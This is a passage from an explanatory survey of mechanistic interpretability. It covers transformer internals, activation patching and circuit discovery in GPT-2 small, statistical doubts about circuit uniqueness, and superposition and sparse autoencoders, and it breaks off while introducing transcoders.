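# Mechanistic interpretability and the study of algorithms that emerge in training

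## Neural networks, training and the search for algorithms inside them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network and change some of them to see how the output changes. This work is needed because nobody writes those numbers by hand. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They describe training as finding settings that implement "neural algorithms", with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. In related work, researchers study when and why such algorithms form during training.

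### Parameters, activations and training

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The values the formula produces between a particular input and its output are called activations, and they change with the input while the parameters stay the same. In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of parameters, adds a second set of parameters, and passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each resulting entry is the activation of one neuron. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication and addition.

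Training starts from random parameters. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss on a batch of examples, and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

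new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The training program repeats this step many thousands of times. The rule contains nothing specific to grammar or addition. If a network ends up with a procedure for adding numbers, the procedure came from many small changes, each chosen to improve the predictions on some batch.

A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment of training, so a series of checkpoints shows how the parameters changed. Public model families such as Pythia, a suite of language models trained on an openly available text collection, include intermediate checkpoints, which let outsiders study the whole course of training. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce equally good networks with very different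 parameters. Part of that difference is trivial, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the parameters without changing the function the network computes. A list of parameter values is therefore a poor description of what a network has learned, so researchers look for a description in terms of variables and steps.

### One transformer layer, step by step

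Most of this research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. For example, a transformer might be given the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays", with each word as one token (adapted from Sawant and Krejčí, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

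The first half of the layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At "plays", a head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and at "plays" and each earlier position it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, gives one score per position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at "plays". If most of the weight falls on "Jordan", the stream at "plays" then carries information about Jordan. The query and key matrices determine where the head copies information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical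 Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that one can study these two parts of a head separately.

The second half is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP: a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and another matrix multiplication, applied at each position on its own. In an idealised version of the example, the MLP at "plays" receives a stream that contains both "Michael Jordan" and "sport" and adds a vector that stands for basketball. Writing h for the residual stream, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the whole layer is

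h′ = h + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In this example, "basketball" should get one of the highest.

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of every head and MLP. Because the last multiplication is linear, the logit for "basketball" splits into the same sum, with one term per component. This is a large part of why transformers are convenient to analyze. However, the sum shows only direct contributions, so it would miss a head that affects the logit only by supplying information to a later MLP.

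Elhage and colleagues also described a model with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the logits. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it reproduces the statistics of word pairs, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

### From early network analysis to the circuits programme

Attempts to read networks are much older than transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work, which showed that networks can learn representations spread over many units, with some neurons encoding interpretable properties of the concepts involved. In the 1990s Giles and colleagues, and later Omlin and Giles, extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. A finite-state automaton is a list of states with rules for moving between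 them, so these researchers were already recovering algorithms in a fairly strict sense. Probing, a different approach, flourished between 2016 and 2019. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations.

The modern programme took its shape from an essay about image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims, mostly on the strength of a network called InceptionV1:

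1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

A feature, as the term is now generally used, is a property of the input that a network represents internally. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. The claim is stated in terms of directions because many neurons do not represent a single property. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, which they called superposition. A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that carry out an identifiable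 computation. In the essay, the components were features, but later work on transformers also includes whole attention heads and MLPs.

Their most thoroughly studied example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. When the researchers optimised an image to excite one of these neurons, the image showed curves. Photographs that strongly excited the neuron contained curves at the expected angle, and when the researchers rotated those photographs, it stopped responding and its neighbour in the family became active. The weights from the previous layer were arranged in the shape of a curve. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. This is good evidence for one family of neurons in an early layer, though the researchers acknowledged that the neurons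 might also respond to some rare second kind of stimulus.

The third claim had far less evidence. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but called this evidence anecdotal. They labelled all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have survived, but the third was badly wrong.

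The field turned to language models at the end of 2021. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic likened their task to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They started with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with both attention and an MLP. They admitted that they had had much less success with MLPs and called the omission a major weakness. The simplification let them write a small transformer as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to logits, each of which a person can inspect alone.

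### What would count as finding an algorithm

Plausible explanations of a network are easy to invent, so a claim to have found an algorithm needs strong evidence. It has to name the variables the network represents and the operations it performs on them, identify the components that hold each variable and carry out each operation, and support every part with an intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network. In a rectangle detector, for example, some components might find edges, others might find right angles, and a final component might check whether there are four right angles.

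*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an algorithm as a graph without loops, whose nodes are input, output and inner variables. One computes each node from the nodes that feed into it, and can also set an inner variable to a chosen value and compute what follows. A map from activations to values of the variables specifies where the algorithm is in the network. Running part of the network and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm.

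The XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows why a network's inner variables need their own test. One algorithm for XOR computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and returns 1 if the former is true and the latter is false. Another computes "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and returns 1 if either is true. The two algorithms agree on every input, so outputs alone cannot distinguish them, but an intervention might. For example, researchers can run the network on inputs 1 and 0, where it outputs 1, and replace the activations thought to hold "both inputs are 1" with those from a run on 1 and 1. If the network uses the first algorithm and those activations do hold that variable, the output must change to 0.

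Even this test may not identify a single algorithm. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to enumerate every candidate explanation. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that had learned XOR perfectly, they found many different circuits that each reproduced the whole behaviour, and more than one algorithm that passed the intervention tests with a perfect score. Passing the tests therefore shows that an algorithm is a correct account by those tests, but not that it is the only one. Nobody can run the same enumeration on large networks, so it is hard to say whether they allow as many explanations.

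The map between network and algorithm also needs a limit on its complexity. Barez and colleagues report a finding by Sutter and colleagues that an arbitrarily complicated map can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen algorithm, in which case the map is doing the computing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the further worry that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs that researchers used to locate it. An explanation meant to predict behaviour on new inputs, or after further training, must meet a stricter standard than one that only fits the cases already seen.

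A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. For example, a probe might well recover the number of letters in "Jordan" from the stream at "plays", even though the prediction of "basketball" makes no use of that fact. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three conditions for activations to count as representing a property. The information must be present, removing it must make the network worse at the relevant task, and inserting it from another input must make the network respond as if the present input had the property. A probe tests only the first condition. When testing the second, an unchanged output after a removal does not prove that the information was unused, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

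### Three meanings of "emergent"

Writers on neural networks use the word "emergent" in at least three ways. It can describe something that nobody programmed, something that appeared during training, or an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) uses the third definition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell give a standard example of it in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025): on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

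Some of that suddenness may come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right about 13% of the time; at 90% per digit, the figure is 73%. Steady improvement in per-digit accuracy can therefore look like a leap when only whole answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that reported emergent abilities are artefacts of this sort, though Barez and colleagues point to sharp changes in smoother measures too. Comparing finished models of different sizes does not show what any of them computes or how it came to do so. Here, an emergent algorithm is a step-by-step computation that training produced in a network without anyone programming it. This definition combines the first two meanings and leaves out scale. It does not require suddenness either, since a mechanism can grow gradually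 while the behaviour that depends on it changes suddenly.

Krakauer and colleagues would find even this too generous. They argue that emergence, in complexity science, requires a new and smaller description of a system that still predicts what it does without the microscopic detail, and that most claims of emergence in language models don't include one. The requirement seems fair, and a well-tested algorithm would largely meet it. They doubt that such a description will be found for language models, and quote Anthropic researchers as saying that only an enormous causal graph describes some of these mechanisms faithfully.

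Researchers can ask what algorithm a network computes and how training produced it. Most interpretability research asks only the first question and treats the trained network as a fixed object. Naomi Saphra argued in 2023 that this is risky, because someone who sees only the final checkpoint can mistake the function or origin of its structures. Studying how an algorithm develops also depends on understanding the finished network, because researchers need something to measure at each checkpoint and have usually found it by analyzing the finished network first.

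## Finding a circuit by intervening on a trained network

To find which parts of a trained network produce a behaviour, researchers change some of its activations and record how the output changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that most of these studies follow. A researcher chooses a narrow behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a metric, then decides how finely to divide the network, for example into whole attention heads and MLPs or into single neurons. The researcher then intervenes many times, trying to remove as many components and connections as possible while preserving the behaviour.

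The behaviour has to be narrow because a vague one would mix several circuits. For example, the language model GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. This task is known as Greater-Than, and its metric is the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to the others.

### Patching one activation

The basic intervention is activation patching, which replaces one of a network's activations with the corresponding activation from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides it into three runs. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites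 one activation, say the output of one attention head, with the value saved from the clean run, and the model computes everything after that head as usual. If this raises the probability of "Paris" relative to "Rome", the head's output carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the rest of the model uses it.

The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Researchers then place the patched run on a scale between the other two:

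recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2.5 after patching the head. The patch has recovered (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75 of the gap. This score is not the head's own share of the effect, because the head's output in the clean run also includes what earlier components contributed. Several heads in a row could each score 0.75. Some researchers measure the probability of the right answer instead, but Zhang and Nanda advise against it, partly because it can miss components that make that answer less likely.

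In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" to mean putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour needs the original. The two can give very different results. If a component responds only when both A and B are active, denoising A alone changes nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If the component responds when either A or B is active, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising A alone changes nothing because B is still active.

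The corrupted prompt also determines which components the experiment can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals components that deal with the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with an Italian one reveals components that deal with the language. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that establishes that the answer is a country, because both prompts call for a country.

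### Ablation and path patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and it does not always need a matching prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes the average over a set of prompts, which removes only what varies across the set. Resample ablation substitutes the activation from a different prompt, so noising is one form of it. Its advocates argue that zeros and averages push the model into states that no real input produces.

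Another method corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, and it raises the same worry. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used such noise to trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL to its early-middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject of each sentence with a similar one, the peak effect in those layers fell to between a fifth and a half of its original size. They did not conclude that the noise had produced an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model the replacement gave the sharper result. Still, a conclusion about where a model stores facts should not depend this much on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt.

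Patching a head normally affects every component after it. Path patching changes only what one component sends to one chosen target. It can therefore distinguish two arrangements that otherwise look alike: head A affects the output only through head B, or A affects the output directly while B reads and amplifies A's signal.

### The indirect object study

Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which became the standard example of the whole approach. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit for the correct name exceeded the logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. This comparison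 ignores all other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the task, probably because some other word often outranks both names.

A person could solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that appears twice and saying the one that is left. The researchers argued that the model does the same, using 26 attention heads in seven classes:

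| Class | Where it acts | Where it looks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | first "John" | copy information about "John" one word forward |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | last word | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
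| Name mover heads | last word | "Mary" | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | last word | the names | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | last word | varies | copy names when the regular name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the logits. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads near the end of the network, this sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to nothing else. That name then ranked among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared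 with less than 20% for an average head.

To find where the name movers get their preference for "Mary", the researchers next patched the paths into their queries. Four S-inhibition heads mattered most, and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These heads send both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the position had the larger effect. The researchers traced the position signal back to the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position signal differed reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads were therefore passing on a pointer to the name rather than the name itself,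 which I think few people would have guessed from the task.

Ablating all three name movers at once unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads compensated. Four of these backup heads already behaved much like name movers, while the rest did other things, such as copying both names equally. Backup heads are a serious problem for the method because they make a component look less important than it is when an experimenter removes it. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about this. They cite a later study in which other components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution, so the experimenter could still observe the remaining 30%.

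### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. They ran C by mean-ablating every head outside it.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only attention heads, because the researchers left all the MLPs running. The model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

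Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. It was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the K that made this gap largest, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the logit difference they were trying to explain. The sets that produced large gaps contained heads from several classes, and nobody had an interpretation for them.

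Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads whose removal left that head with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, a lenient threshold.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test of a circuit. When the researchers left out the backup heads and the negative name movers, the simpler circuit's gap to the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the gap for the fuller circuit they proposed. A prediction gave better support. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it err more often. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John's gift raised the share of cases where the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. With a sentence about John inserted instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of inserting such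 a sentence without knowing the circuit.

Later tests have given more support to the published list of heads than to the idea that those heads are easy to find. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads, every head they detected belonged to the published circuit, but with swapped names they found only one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate token heads. With random noise, one duplicate token head appeared to harm performance. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) used the same task to study what can go wrong when researchers patch one direction in activation space instead of a whole component. Such a patch can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which can then be mistaken for the mechanism the model normally uses. Wu and colleagues replied, correctly, that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model, but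 this is a weaker claim than having found the mechanism.

### Automating the search

Finding the indirect object circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph and asks of each connection, or edge, whether the behaviour needs it. The steps are:

1. Start with the whole graph and move from the output towards the input.
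2. At each component, replace what one incoming edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, although researchers usually like zero ablation least.

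ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from gradients. If an edge carries the activation e and L is the metric, then

L(e_corrupted) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken at the clean activation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every edge, so the whole estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the size of the last term and kept the highest, a method they called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

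The formula is a linear approximation around the clean activation, so it fails where the metric's response is not linear. Suppose the metric rises by 1 for each unit of an activation above zero and ignores values below zero. If the clean activation is −1 and the corrupted one is 3, patching changes the metric by 3, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at −1 is zero. With KL divergence as the metric, the estimate is zero for every edge, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is zero.

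*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a remedy called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75, and 0.75 × 4 gives the correct answer of 3. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the points lie on a straight line between the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts.

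On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them by about a factor of two. Yet EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is odd, because EAP only approximates the procedure that ACDC carries out exactly. The reason may be that a rough ranking is enough, or that hand-found circuits are a poor standard. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* gives some support to the second explanation, because it showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one without being faithful to the model.

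### Several circuits for one behaviour

Backup heads are an example of a more general difficulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates it with a network that has one input, 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does one with only B, or one with both. Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out the one with both, which is the true one, but leave a tie between the other two. Further interventions can distinguish these circuits. For example, if the experimenter sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

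Patching one component at a time also misses effects that depend on two components changing together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much this can miss in an idealised case. If the output is a polynomial of degree up to three in two components, it has ten possible terms, three of which multiply the components together. When the connection between the components is linear apart from a constant, single patches cannot detect 30% of the possibilities, which matches those three terms out of ten. With five components, the figure is 71.4%. With other kinds of connection, such as softmax, single patches miss different interactions.

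The ambiguity is large even in the tiny XOR network described earlier. Méloux and colleagues counted 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of mapping them onto the network passed every intervention test. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

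These counts overstate the number of different algorithms because they include explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons. The ambiguity also shrank when one network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. Language models have far more to learn, so there is some reason to hope that they are less ambiguous. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

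For someone who only wants to predict or control a model, several working explanations may be no problem.

### Untrained networks and unstable circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that was standard at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Similarly, in interpretability, Sutter and colleagues found a match between a random network and a chosen algorithm, and circuit searches and probes have produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

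The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

so 20 copies are enough to reach 0.048. The paper applies this test to probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of the language model BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from its randomised versions. In Pythia-160m, by contrast, the later layers encoded the location of places clearly better than random layers did. The test therefore doesn't reject everything. It is also, as the paper admits, a low bar, because a circuit can beat a random network and still be one of thousands that fit.

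The larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would also report the uncertainty and, where several explanations fit equally well, the whole set. Someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm can accept this proposal, since finding that algorithm requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

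Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied this approach to circuit searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. Even when they measured an edge's effect exactly, by patching, its standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They also resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the search each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each would therefore share about 72 edges.

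The choice of settings mattered even more. On the Greater-Than task in one Llama model, two variants of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, although each matched the model on about 80% of prompts.

These results are worrying, but they don't show that the networks are ambiguous. The circuits from redrawn prompts disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, which means many were poor, and poor circuits may well vary more than good ones. The measure also counts every edge equally, so a circuit could have a stable core while its other edges change. The researchers tentatively suggest counting a circuit as stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 80%.

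### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), introduced by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, is a shared test for these methods. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and MIB measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A second metric, CMD, measures how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full model's across those sizes (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). MIB's circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so they are coarser than those in newer work that first splits activations into features with sparse autoencoders or draws attribution graphs.

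*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in a competition on MIB combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. This fits the variance results, because if each search is noisy, averaging several searches should help.

A good MIB score means that a method found the right part of the network, but it gives little information about what that part does. People still do most of the explaining. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduced what it describes as the first benchmark for AI agents on this step, which requires working out what each component does and how the components fit together.

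### Why the circuit is there

All of these experiments describe one set of parameters, after training has ended. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network at each training step and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. Testing this would require retraining the model without dropout and looking for backup heads, since more patching of the trained model can't show why they formed.

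The finished model also does not show when the name movers appeared, or whether the model solved the task some other way before they did. Patching an earlier checkpoint could show whether the circuit existed at that point, but the indirect object study had only the final parameters. The study also did not compare models trained from different seeds. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the researchers again found a small number of heads that directly affect the logits, but some of these did not attend to either name. The two models differ in size as well as in their random starting parameters, so this comparison does not show what a second GPT-2 small, trained from another seed, would contain.

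## Splitting a trained network into readable parts

Patching and ablation need a list of parts to work on. The architecture supplies attention heads and MLPs, but each MLP in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, so learning that a whole MLP matters for a task explains very little. The next smaller part is the single neuron, but for several years neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. At Anthropic, a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer transformer on a rubric that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater had no hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

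Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated, as the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts does. Sometimes the things may be related by a concept the observer lacks. A discussion under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which rises when two gases mix and also in processes that look nothing like that. Someone who had never heard of entropy might think a neuron that tracks it was responding to several unrelated things. Superposition is a more specific explanation, in which the features really are unrelated and share a neuron only because the network represents them in overlapping directions.

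### Three features in two dimensions

Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. A network with two neurons can still represent three features if it points them 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network recovers the right features at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and all three readings are 0.

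Whether this overlap helps the network depends on how often the features are active together. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on only about 0.7% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens on half of all inputs, and the network would do better to drop one feature and represent the other two without overlap. Anthropic researchers who trained small networks on artificial data found overlapping arrangements when the features were sparse, meaning rarely active.

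Neither neuron in the example can be interpreted alone, because the first neuron's value changes with all three features and the second's with two of them. A network with more dimensions has much more to gain from sharing neurons among features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If language models do this, researchers have to find the directions that represent features, and inspecting neurons one at a time will not reveal them.

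### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second and much simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. The SAE takes an activation vector x from the model, turns it into a longer list f of feature activations, and rebuilds x from that list:

encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

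decoder: x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors d₁ to dₙ form the dictionary, and the terms b_dec and b_enc are constants that training also adjusts.

The first part of the loss trains the SAE to reconstruct the model's activations. This is not enough by itself, because an SAE with twice as many features as dimensions could copy x perfectly, without revealing anything new, by giving each neuron one feature for its positive values and another for its negative ones. The second part adds a penalty for every active feature, so training favours a dictionary that can describe each input with a few entries. In the three-feature example, the penalty for storing the second feature is 1 with the correct dictionary, but 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 with a dictionary made of the neurons' own axes. The constant λ sets the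 trade-off between reconstruction error and a shorter description. Researchers also fix the length of each dictionary vector at 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature it finds. If a single feature is present with strength a, and the SAE's estimate is f, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

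Early results were encouraging. In Anthropic's one-layer transformer, the median interpretability score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons. In 2024 the company trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When researchers held its activation at ten times the usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the output.

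Reconstruction was much less impressive. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's residual stream activations with reconstructions from one of the best SAEs of the time usually lowered its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. In his view, most papers hid this by reporting the loss on a linear scale, where capturing a small fraction of the features can look like capturing nearly all of them. Studying a circuit requires SAEs at several layers at once, which may worsen the predictions further.

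### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what an activation vector contains, but not how the network computed it. Suppose that one SAE feature comes before an MLP and another comes after it. The effect of the first on the second passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it can be different on every input. A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP. It has the same sparse middle layer as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output:

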